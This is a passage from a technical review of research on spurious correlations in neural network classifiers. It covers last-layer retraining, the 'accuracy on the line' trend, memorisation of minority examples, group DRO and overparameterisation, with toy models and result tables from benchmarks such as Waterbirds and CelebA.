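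The results were less favourable to the argument when two features predicted the label equally well. When shape and colour always went together, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training, but shape was much less so. In two layers of one architecture, shape was less decodable after training than before, although it predicted every label correctly.

The clearest negative result came from the easy and exclusive-or features described earlier. Probes could recover the easy feature even when it did not predict the label, but they could recover the exclusive-or feature reliably only when the network relied on it. Nonlinear probes did little better. Probes could still decode single input values from the exclusive-or half with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept information about the individual values but not about their exclusive-or. Hermann and Lampinen advise practitioners not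 to assume that a network represents a feature just because that feature is relevant to the label.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reached a more optimistic conclusion for larger networks. In their method, deep feature reweighting, they first train a network as usual on the skewed data. They then discard the last layer, freeze the rest of the network, and fit a logistic regression to its activations on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. This regression becomes the new last layer.

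In their main experiments, they took the balanced data from the validation set, keeping every example from the smallest group and cutting the other groups to the same size. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets, using a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, and averaged the resulting weights.

The two-feature model shows why the choice of checkpoint might not matter to this method. Let x_s and x_c be the frozen activations. On balanced data the spurious feature is useless, so m_s = 0, which makes b_s and the off-diagonal entry of H zero. The new weights are then

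w_s = 0 and w_c = m_c/a_c.

Neither depends on how long the original training lasted. In the catch-up case, the model had 10% accuracy under reversal until t = 163, but refitting its weights on balanced data at t = 5.6 would have raised this to 100%. The calculation assumes that x_c is available from the start, but a real network has to learn it or inherit it from pretraining.

Retraining greatly improved worst-group accuracy on all four benchmarks that Kirichenko and colleagues tried. Average accuracy, with groups weighted as in the training set, fell:

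| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the new figures are close to those of group DRO, which had worst-group accuracies of 91.4% and 88.9%. Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of the worst group and requires a group label for every training example.

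Kirichenko and colleagues also looked for the core feature without retraining anything. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested them on birds against plain grey:

| Backgrounds matching the bird in training | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
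| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any minority examples, but it classified birds on a grey background about as well as the network trained on balanced data. Its output must have depended on the bird all along, but the background outweighed the bird when the two indicated different classes. Consistent with this, the class scores for an image were close to the sum of the scores for its background alone and its bird alone, as in the two-feature model.

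### Whether the features change during training

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining to measure how well a linear layer can extract the core feature, regardless of how the original last layer used it. On Waterbirds, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for ordinary training and left it almost unchanged for group DRO, at 90% compared with 90.6% before. On all six of their datasets, the specialised methods beat ordinary training by at most one or two points after retraining. The advantage of these methods seems to come mostly from better weights in the last layer.

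Some methods give small groups or small classes more weight in the loss. On several datasets, their worst-group accuracy fell during training, so early stopping was crucial. After retraining, however, checkpoints with and without early stopping performed about equally well. Izmailov and colleagues also found that, for ordinary training and group DRO, the number of iterations had a relatively small effect on accuracy after retraining.

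These results suggest that networks may give spurious features more weight late in training while preserving the information about core features. This lends some support to the view that reliance on shortcuts grows late. The core features stay roughly as decodable as before, but predictions can still get worse for a user who keeps the network's original last layer.

The effect of weight decay also differed before and after retraining. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about five points below the best setting, but the highest afterwards.

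Pretraining weakens the evidence about training length, particularly on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, fitted only a new last layer on Waterbirds, and reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole network before fitting the last layer raised this to 92.9%. Because the pretrained network already represented much of the core feature, the length of fine-tuning could hardly have had a large effect. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary test of feature learning. On the other image datasets, training the whole network improved accuracy after last-layer retraining for every model they considered. Networks that started from random weights were not competitive on Waterbirds or on satellite images, and fell short by a smaller margin on CelebA.

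### When the last layer has nothing to work with

Kirichenko and colleagues found one clear exception in their own experiments. They trained networks from random weights on stacked images like those of Murali and colleagues. The top half showed the spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed the core feature, which was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% for all three core features. Fitting a new last layer on balanced data then gave high accuracy for the digits and clothing but not for the vehicles. When the top digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, a new last layer recovered all three core features almost as well as a network trained on the core half alone.

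Retraining failed when the shortcut was both perfect and much simpler than the core feature. It can also do poorly when the shortcut is imperfect. On Vasudeva and colleagues' vehicle images, where the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time, the network trained by SGD reached only 71% accuracy in the worst group after retraining.

In a network like those of Qiu and colleagues, where different units learn the core and spurious features, retraining the last layer can help by giving the spurious units less weight. It helps much less if the core units never developed. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) states that the method succeeds only if the network has learned both features during ordinary training and relies too heavily on the spurious one within the last layer. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this a "highly nontrivial" assumption that lacks theoretical justification.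 In their XOR theorem, the response to the core feature is still close to its initial size at the end of the training period it covers.

*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that retraining the last layer sometimes falls short, and that representations in intermediate layers are less sensitive to distribution shift than those just before the output. When retraining the last layer fails, an earlier layer may therefore still represent the core feature.

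Retraining the last layer also has a limited effect on which features a network relies on. ImageNet classifiers tend to classify by texture when an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of such a classifier on images with their original textures removed, which raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave a share of 81.4%.

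### A line through thousands of models

Izmailov and colleagues also compared networks with different architectures and pretraining. After retraining, worst-group accuracy rose roughly linearly with ID accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and the satellite images. Before retraining, the relation on Waterbirds was much looser, and many models had worst-group accuracy near 20% despite differences in ID accuracy. The other argument that training length is not what matters is based on a close relation between the two kinds of accuracy.

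Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) assembled the main evidence in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large image networks, and measured each one's ID and OOD accuracy. They plotted the results after applying the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a straight line in raw accuracy could not continue.

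On many shifts the transformed points lay close to a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for:

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
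| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Checkpoints saved during training also lay on the line. Miller and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 after every epoch and found a linear fit with an R² of 0.99. They report that training duration did not change the linear trend under four other shifts either. In these cases early stopping moves a model along the line but not above it, so it gives no effective robustness.

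An R² of 0.99 could still hide small effects late in training. The standard deviation of the scatter around the line is a tenth of that of the transformed OOD accuracies. If the accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5, the scatter's is 0.05, or about 1.4 percentage points at an accuracy of 80%. A one-point decline over the last few epochs would be hard to see on a plot that begins with barely trained networks.

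### Why a line appears, and what breaks it

Miller and colleagues give a simple setting that produces such a line. The label y is ±1, and the input is Gaussian with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in each of d directions. A linear classifier with weight vector θ of length 1 then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). After the shift, the mean is qμ + rΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation is cσ. This gives

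Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (q/c) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (r/(cσ)) θ·Δ.

The first term is a straight line with slope q/c. The second term depends on θ·Δ, which is about 1/√d because a random direction Δ in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed θ. With d = 100,000 and r/(cσ) = 0.5, the paper's bound implies that the deviation from the line is below about 0.004 with 95% probability. If the slope is 0.7, a model with 95% ID accuracy has 87.5% OOD accuracy, and one with 99% ID accuracy has 94.8%.

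The result requires Δ to be independent of θ, meaning that the shift does not favour any direction the classifier has learned to use. This condition fails when a spurious correlation reverses, because the shift is then along a direction the classifier learned to use during training.

A two-dimensional case, constructed here, shows the effect. Let the spurious and core features each have mean y and standard deviation 1, and let the mean of the spurious feature become −y after the shift. A classifier with weights (w_s, w_c) of length 1 has ID accuracy Φ(w_c + w_s) and OOD accuracy Φ(w_c − w_s):

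| w_s | w_c | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.38 | 0.92 | 90.4% | 70.6% |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 92.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.92 | 0.38 | 90.4% | 29.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% |

A model that starts with the core feature and adds the spurious one moves down from the top row, gaining ID accuracy and losing OOD accuracy. A model that starts with the spurious feature and adds the core one moves up from the bottom row and gains both. The catch-up view therefore predicts a positive relation between the two accuracies on tasks where the spurious feature comes first, so finding one does not rule out reliance on that feature.

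### Inverse patterns in real data

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions. The most striking was Camelyon17, in which models detect tumours in tissue images and the OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a pattern in this scatter. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random seeds, froze everything but the last layer, and retrained that layer for between one and ten epochs, with ten seeds for each. When they plotted the resulting classifiers separately for each original network, higher ID accuracy mostly went with lower OOD accuracy as the number of epochs changed.

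The range of ID accuracy was narrow, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty that made them respond to different features. These covered a much wider range. In some plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy at first and then fell, which suggests that OOD performance is best at an intermediate level of ID accuracy. The penalised classifiers show that better trade-offs exist, but they do not show that ordinary training reaches them. Ordinary training did produce the inverse pattern across epochs, although the pattern was fainter there.

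This experiment also bears on the representation argument because the features were frozen, so training length changed OOD accuracy only through the last layer's weights. The stopping time still mattered with good features because the last layer was trained on skewed data instead of balanced data.

Teney and colleagues then trained on five more datasets, this time training whole networks, and found inverse patterns of varying strength on four. On Waterbirds and on a dataset of scientific papers whose topics change over the years, they marked the epochs with the highest ID and highest OOD accuracy in each run. Choosing between these epochs involved a clear trade-off, and they conclude that ID validation was poorly suited to early stopping on these datasets.

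### How selection hides the trade-off

Wenzel and colleagues found no such trade-off in an earlier large study of fine-tuned models, which Teney and colleagues attribute to the choice of models. When Teney and colleagues kept only classifiers trained for ten epochs and put all ten original networks on one plot, the inverse patterns disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, with nearly constant ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy, similar to a pattern in the earlier study.

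That result arises because fixing the number of epochs removes the variation that reveals the trade-off, and pooling networks with different overall OOD accuracy hides what remains. Selecting models by ID accuracy also hides the trade-off. In the two-dimensional case above, keeping only models with ID accuracy above 90% would discard the most robust one and leave OOD accuracies of 29% to 71% with no clear trend. Teney and colleagues criticise one benchmark study for tuning its methods for ID accuracy and then reporting no relation between ID and OOD performance, and another for discarding every model whose ID accuracy was below the maximum.

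Their theoretical example is a linear regression. The core features determine the target y up to some noise, and each spurious feature equals y plus noise whose size depends on the distribution. They prove that if this noise changes enough after the shift, adding a spurious feature to the model lowers its ID loss and raises its OOD loss.

The smallest version has one feature of each kind. Let y = x_c + ε, where ε has variance 1, and let x_s equal y plus noise with standard deviation 0.5 in training and 2 after the shift. Consider predictions of the form (1 − k)x_c + k·x_s. The expected squared error is (1 − k)² + 0.25k² in distribution and (1 − k)² + 4k² after the shift:

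| Weight k on the spurious feature | ID loss | OOD loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

The theorem compares the top row, the best model without the spurious feature, with the bottom row, the best model for the training distribution. If training moved gradually from one to the other, the OOD loss would first fall and then rise while the ID loss fell throughout, much as they do on Camelyon17. This can happen without the spurious feature reversing, since here it only becomes noisier. But the theorem compares fitted models with different sets of features and does not show that gradient descent adds the spurious feature last.

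### Whether benchmarks favour the line

Teney and colleagues expect a positive relation when the shift is mild and an inverse one when many predictive features become misleading. If they are right, how often the linear trend appears depends partly on which shifts researchers study. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks are meant to test robustness to shifts in spurious correlations that harm OOD performance, but do not include such shifts. It would then be unsurprising that ordinary training often has the highest OOD accuracy on these benchmarks. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* provides complementary evidence that benchmarks in which the non-causal correlations reverse after the shift do not show a strong positive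 relation.

A benchmark's average can also conceal harmful shifts. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a gradient-based search, OODSelect, to find subsets of the OOD examples on which the linear trend does not hold. Such a search may find some subsets by chance, or merely collect difficult or mislabelled images. Chance and difficulty are less likely explanations here because the researchers describe their subsets as semantically coherent and, according to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, separated out examples that are simply hard to classify.

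Noise in the training data can also break the trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated, and proves a lower bound on OOD error for a linear classifier under these conditions. With further training, models that fit noisy examples through irrelevant inputs may gain ID accuracy but get worse under the shift.

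None of this shows how often inverse patterns occur in practice, which Teney and colleagues also consider hard to estimate. The linear trend is well established for newly collected test sets and several other shifts, but it is weak evidence about a shift that reverses a correlation the model has learned.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Under the representation argument, stopping time is a secondary decision for someone with group-balanced data. They can use any checkpoint at which the network has learned the core feature, and they can test for this directly by retraining the last layer on balanced data. A network trained from random weights may need to train for some time before it passes this test. Izmailov and colleagues' results suggest preferring models that have high ID accuracy before retraining, although they compared different networks, not checkpoints from one run.

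Without balanced data, the argument doesn't help the user choose a checkpoint. The user has to keep the last layer fitted to the skewed data, and further training can make its weights better or worse. A user who has balanced data could use it to select a checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, but Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using it to improve the model instead.

Where the linear trend holds, the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy should also be close to the best under the shift. Training length then matters as much as it does for ID accuracy, because an undertrained network does worse on both distributions. The trend rules out only an extra gain from stopping before ID accuracy peaks. Such a gain was available on Waterbirds, where Teney and colleagues found a trade-off between the epoch with the best ID accuracy and the epoch with the best accuracy under the shift.

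## What late training does with examples that contradict the shortcut

After a network has learned a shortcut, most of its remaining loss comes from minority examples. For wide networks, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves that while the network relies more on the spurious feature than on the core one, the expected loss is below log 2 on majority examples and above log 2 on minority ones. (Log 2 is the loss from giving both classes equal probability.) With further training, the network can reduce the minority loss by learning the core feature, which also raises its accuracy on new minority examples. It can instead memorise each minority example by details no other example shares, and keep using the shortcut for the rest. The training loss approaches zero in both cases, so training curves don't show which has happened.

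### Learning and memorising at the same time

To show what the outcome depends on, we extend the two-feature model so that it can memorise examples. Each training example has its own noise vector, perpendicular to all the others and with squared length V. A weight along one example's noise vector changes the output on that example only. The core feature has amplitude a_c and always agrees with the label. The shortcut has a much larger amplitude and agrees with the label on a share p_s of the examples. It disagrees on the other n_min, which are the minority examples.

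Under squared loss, training first fits the shortcut, which brings r_s to 2p_s − 1. The core feature and the noise vectors then reduce the remaining error together. For each unit of this error that the noise vectors remove, the core feature removes

A = 4p_s a_c² n_min / V.

The number of minority examples appears here because they all pull on the same core weight, while each noise vector receives a pull from only one example. When training ends,

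r_c = A / (1 + A) and r_s = (2p_s − 1) / (1 + A).

The model classifies new minority examples correctly if r_c exceeds r_s. With a_c = 1, V = 400 and p_s = 0.95, the final values are:

| Minority examples | All training examples | r_c | r_s | New minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.09 | 0.82 | wrong |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.61 | wrong |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.49 | 0.46 | right |
| 400 | 8,000 | 0.79 | 0.19 | right |

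Training accuracy is 100% and the minority share is 5% in every row. Only the number of minority examples differs. Reliance on the shortcut falls throughout the second stage in all four cases, so memorising makes longer training less helpful here, but not harmful.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without such noise on artificial data in which the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time. Without noise features, the model learned the shortcut first, then shifted to the core feature and classified new minority examples correctly. With noise features, it memorised the minority examples and kept relying on the shortcut, much as in the linear experiment of Puli and colleagues. Bayat and colleagues also prove that a linear model's final solution relies only on the core feature if there are no noise features. With enough noise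 features and a strong enough shortcut, the model's prediction on a new example equals the spurious feature.

On Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much the network's confidence in each training example's label depended on having trained on that example. This dependence was higher for minority examples, as we would expect if the network had memorised them. However, it would also be higher for any unusual bird with few similar images in the training set, so this result doesn't rule out that the network also learned something general from the minority examples.

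### Group DRO and opposite effects of stopping early

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group, so the minority has more influence than in ordinary training. The algorithm, from Sagawa and colleagues in 2019, keeps a weight for each group. At each step it picks a group at random, draws an example from it and multiplies the group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the example's loss and η is a small constant. It rescales the weights to sum to one, then takes a gradient step on the example, with the step size scaled by the group's weight. If one group's loss stays at 2 and another's at 0.1, and η is 0.01, then after 100 updates of each, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's has grown by a factor of e^1.9, about 6.7.

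Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ResNet50 networks with both objectives. They trained to convergence with standard settings, with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and for only one epoch. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| | Ordinary, training set | Ordinary, test set | Group DRO, training set | Group DRO, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, converged | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
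| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, one epoch | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, converged | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, one epoch | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

Stopping after one epoch therefore lowered worst-group test accuracy under ordinary training and raised it under group DRO, on both datasets. The training-set columns help explain why. A converged network fits nearly every training example, so it is close to optimal for both objectives and group DRO has little left to correct. After one epoch, a network cannot fit every example, so its objective determines which ones it fits. Ordinary training fits the small groups poorly because they barely affect the average loss.

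The model with noise vectors shows the same contrast. Under ordinary training, reliance on the shortcut soon reaches 2p_s − 1 and then falls. If every group has equal total weight, examples where the shortcut agrees with the label count as much as those where it disagrees, so reliance starts at zero. It then rises, because as the model memorises the minority examples their error shrinks and no longer offsets the majority's pull towards the shortcut. Both runs end at the same solution, since the smallest parameters that fit every example don't depend on how the loss weights the examples. An early checkpoint therefore relies heavily on the shortcut under ordinary training, but only a little when the groups are weighted equally. Real networks need not end at the same solution. The two converged networks differed by 17 points on Waterbirds but were equal on CelebA.

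There is evidence that ordinary training involves both learning and memorising. On Waterbirds, worst-group test accuracy rose from 6.7% after one epoch to 60.0% after 300, and memorising training images can't explain correct answers on new ones. But the converged network classified every training image in its worst group correctly and misclassified 40% of that group's test images, so much of the fit didn't generalise.

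One epoch of Waterbirds is about 38 gradient steps, so these results don't rule out a better checkpoint between the two extremes. In a second experiment, Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalty strengths and kept the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Ordinary training then reached 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, four and seven points above the converged networks. Both gains are less than twice the standard deviations the paper reports for the new figures. Even when group information guided the choice, ordinary training had no checkpoint close to group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%.

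Small groups also need more weight in training than their training loss alone gives them, because the model generalizes worse on them. In the group DRO network with a strong penalty, accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points lower in test than in training for the smallest group, but 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

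### Why a larger network can do worse

If memorising keeps the shortcut in place, a network with more capacity to memorise might do worse on the minority. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* by training models of different sizes. They reweighted the loss so that every group contributed equally, which is simpler than group DRO because the weights stay fixed.

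Experiments on CelebA varied the width of a ResNet10 from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 87.6% on training images and 74.4% on test images. The widest networks fitted every training image, but their worst-group test accuracy was below 40%. On Waterbirds, a classifier was fitted to random combinations of features from a pretrained network. Worst-group test accuracy was 73.4% with 90 combinations, but at most 57.6% for models large enough to fit all the training data. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

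These results apply to the reweighted loss. Under ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size, so making the network smaller is not enough. A small network cannot memorise the minority examples, but ordinary training does little to make it fit them in any other way.

The paper's explanation compares the lengths of weight vectors. With enough noise features, a linear classifier can fit all the training data. Long training then leads to the maximum-margin solution, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Reweighting the examples does not change this solution. Memorising an example requires some weight along its noise vector. Because the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, each memorised example adds a similar amount to the squared length of the weight vector.

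A classifier that uses only the shortcut has to memorise the minority examples, so its squared length grows with n_min. A classifier that uses only the core feature may have to memorise more, because in this analysis the core feature is noisy. If the core feature equals the label plus noise with standard deviation 1, it has the wrong sign on 16% of all examples, and the classifier has to memorise at least those, however large its core weight. If the minority share is 5%, a classifier that uses the shortcut has less than a third as many examples to memorise. The shortest solution therefore keeps the shortcut and memorises the minority examples.

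Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this that also covers classifiers using both features. Their theorem assumes that minority examples make up at most 1 in 2,001 and that the shortcut has very little noise. With enough noise features, worst-group error is at least two-thirds, which is worse than guessing. Without noise features, and with the reweighted loss, it is below a quarter in the limit of infinite data. These conditions are far more extreme than those in Waterbirds, so the theorem shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't predict how large its effect is there.

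In simulations with 3,000 examples, larger models did worse on the worst group only when the majority share was high and the shortcut was informative enough relative to the core feature. With equal groups, larger models did better. Replacing the spurious features with pure noise also removed the harm. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's association with the spurious feature and its test loss on the training distribution, so when the core feature is noisy, some use of the shortcut can improve performance on that distribution.

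By this argument, deleting majority examples should work better than giving them less weight, because deletion changes the solution that training converges to. In the model with noise vectors, deleting majority examples until p_s is 0.5 makes the final r_s zero. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, about ten points above the narrowest network trained on all the data with reweighting. Its average accuracy was about the same.

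### Where memorised examples sit in a network

Memorisation is easy to locate in the linear model, where each example has its own noise direction. Researchers disagree about where it happens in deep networks. *FairDropout* (2025) reports that early studies found it mainly in the later layers, while Maini and colleagues (2023) found that it can occur at any depth.

You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for memorization in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. They ranked the network's channels (groups of weights that each detect one pattern across the image) by the size of their gradients on each group of training images. They then set the top one, two or three channels to zero and measured training accuracy again. Accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points on a minority group, which would be 22 of the 184 landbirds on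 water, and by at most 2.15 points on a majority group. Ranking channels by the size of their weights gave similar results.

Removing these channels lowered accuracy on minority training images in nearly all setups but left test accuracy on the same groups relatively stable. This is the most direct evidence that the channels held information about particular training images, since removing a general bird detector would have lowered test accuracy too. When You and colleagues repeated the test one layer at a time, they found sensitive channels in several early layers, which agrees with the findings of Maini and colleagues.

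The network in these tests had not memorised most of what it got wrong, however:

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

Accuracy fell by about 12 points from training to test in each minority group, which is consistent with memorising. But the network also misclassified more than half of its training examples of landbirds on water. For this group, failing to fit the training examples was a larger problem than fitting them in a way that didn't generalise.

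You et al. then fine-tuned networks to produce similar internal features with and without the sensitive channels. Worst-group test accuracy rose by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA with the ResNet-50. Fine-tuning worked when it started after 40, 50 or 60 epochs of ordinary training, but not after 30, which they attribute to the network not having converged by then. The method also draws on high-loss examples and adds a second loss, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from reducing memorisation.

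### Transformers that leave the shortcut late

Minority examples can also lead a network away from a shortcut it learned much earlier. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) report that this can happen more often when minority examples are rarer, which seems to contradict most of the evidence above.

Their main task gives a small transformer five integers between 0 and 19. The label is whether the sum is odd or even, and the shortcut is whether the largest integer is odd or even. The training set has 16,384 sequences, and the two agree on a share r of them, so r corresponds to p_s. Chou and Hoang trained each network for 15,000 epochs and tested it every 100 epochs on 2,048 new sequences in which the shortcut always gave the wrong answer. They counted a run as generalising if it classified all 2,048 correctly at any of these tests. The table shows the share of 30 runs that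 did so, for networks with one or two layers and one or two attention heads per layer (each head is a separate copy of the attention mechanism):

| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

At r = 0.9, all these networks learned the shortcut within the first 100 epochs, and accuracy on the adversarial sequences fell towards zero. It stayed near zero in nearly all the one-layer networks. In the two-layer networks that generalised, adversarial accuracy began to recover after a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs, while accuracy on majority sequences stayed almost perfect. These runs follow the catch-up pattern, but the delay varies so much that no fixed training length would suit all of them.

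Chou and Hoang suggest that imbalance helps through gradient saturation, which leaves the minority to dominate the gradient. They measured the size of the average gradient on minority sequences relative to majority sequences at the end of training, and the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is −1 when they point in opposite directions:

| | Share r | Gradient ratio | Cosine | r/(1 − r) |
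|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.46 | 1.0 |
| One layer, one head | 0.7 | 2.4 | −0.95 | 2.3 |
| One layer, one head | 0.9 | 8.8 | −0.98 | 9.0 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0.7 | 2.6 | −0.50 | 2.3 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0.9 | 16.8 | −0.08 | 9.0 |

The ratio can be high even when the minority examples aren't moving the network towards the core feature. Training follows the sum of r times the majority gradient and 1 − r times the minority gradient. If the network has settled, this sum is close to zero, so the minority gradient must point opposite to the majority gradient and be about r/(1 − r) times as large. In the one-layer networks at r = 0.7 and 0.9, the minority gradients are larger per example, but there are fewer minority examples, so the two groups' contributions nearly cancel.

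The two-layer networks at r = 0.9 exceed this ratio, and their gradients are no longer opposed on average. But their ratio varies greatly between runs (standard deviation 12.7). It was also measured at the end of training, so the excess may be a result of learning the sum rather than a cause. Chou and Hoang call their evidence correlational and leave direct interventions to future work.

Another explanation is that this shortcut helps the network build the core feature. To use the shortcut, a network has to detect whether the largest integer is odd, and to find whether the sum is odd, it has to detect the same property in all five numbers. Chou and Hoang's measurements of how well attention heads encoded whether each number was odd or even support this explanation. In two-layer, two-head networks at r = 0.9, the score was already 0.80, out of a maximum of 0.867, when the shortcut was at its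 strongest. At r = 0.5, where the shortcut carries no information, the corresponding score was 0.29. A background gives a network no comparable help in recognising a bird, so the benefit of imbalance may not extend to datasets such as Waterbirds. Repeating the experiment with a shortcut unrelated to the numbers, such as an extra symbol, would test this explanation.

The other tasks gave mixed results. When the shortcut was whether the first integer was odd or even, the share of two-layer, two-head runs that generalised again rose from 0% to 77%. When the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by three, an uninformative shortcut agreed with the label a third of the time. With a shortcut based on the first integer, no two-layer, two-head runs generalised at that ratio, compared with 93% at r = 0.15 and 90% at r = 0.5. The 93% is less surprising given that 85% of the training examples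 at r = 0.15 were of the same kind as the adversarial test set. With a shortcut based on the largest integer, the effect of depth reversed. One-layer, one-head networks generalised in 50% of runs at r = 0.5, while no two-layer setup exceeded 27% at any ratio.

### Capacity to compute and capacity to memorise

Extra capacity hurt the reweighted networks on CelebA but usually helped the transformers. These results are compatible if capacity can help a network both memorise exceptions and compute the core feature. Even the narrowest CelebA network could recognise hair colour fairly well, so extra width mostly made exceptions easier to memorise. A one-layer transformer may struggle to combine five numbers, and a second layer makes the core feature easier to compute. In the model with noise vectors, capacity that helps memorisation increases V, while capacity that helps compute the core feature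 increases a_c, and these have opposite effects on A.

An easier task should then need less capacity. When Chou and Hoang restricted the integers to the range from 0 to 10, two-layer, two-head networks generalised in all ten runs at every ratio, including r = 0.5. The number of minority examples may also matter. The transformers had about 1,640 of them even at r = 0.9, compared with 240 in Waterbirds, and a network that has to memorise more exceptions gains more from a rule that covers them all. Neither study varied the two kinds of capacity separately on the same task, so this account is an inference.

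It also doesn't explain why balanced data failed so completely in the larger transformers. The models may have memorised their training sequences, which would leave accuracy on new sequences near 50%, or they may never have fitted those sequences. Comparing training accuracy with accuracy on new balanced sequences would distinguish the two.

### Regularisation and temporary generalisation

Penalising large weights makes memorising harder, but what the network does instead depends on the objective. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty raised worst-group test accuracy under group DRO but lowered it under ordinary training, as the table above shows.

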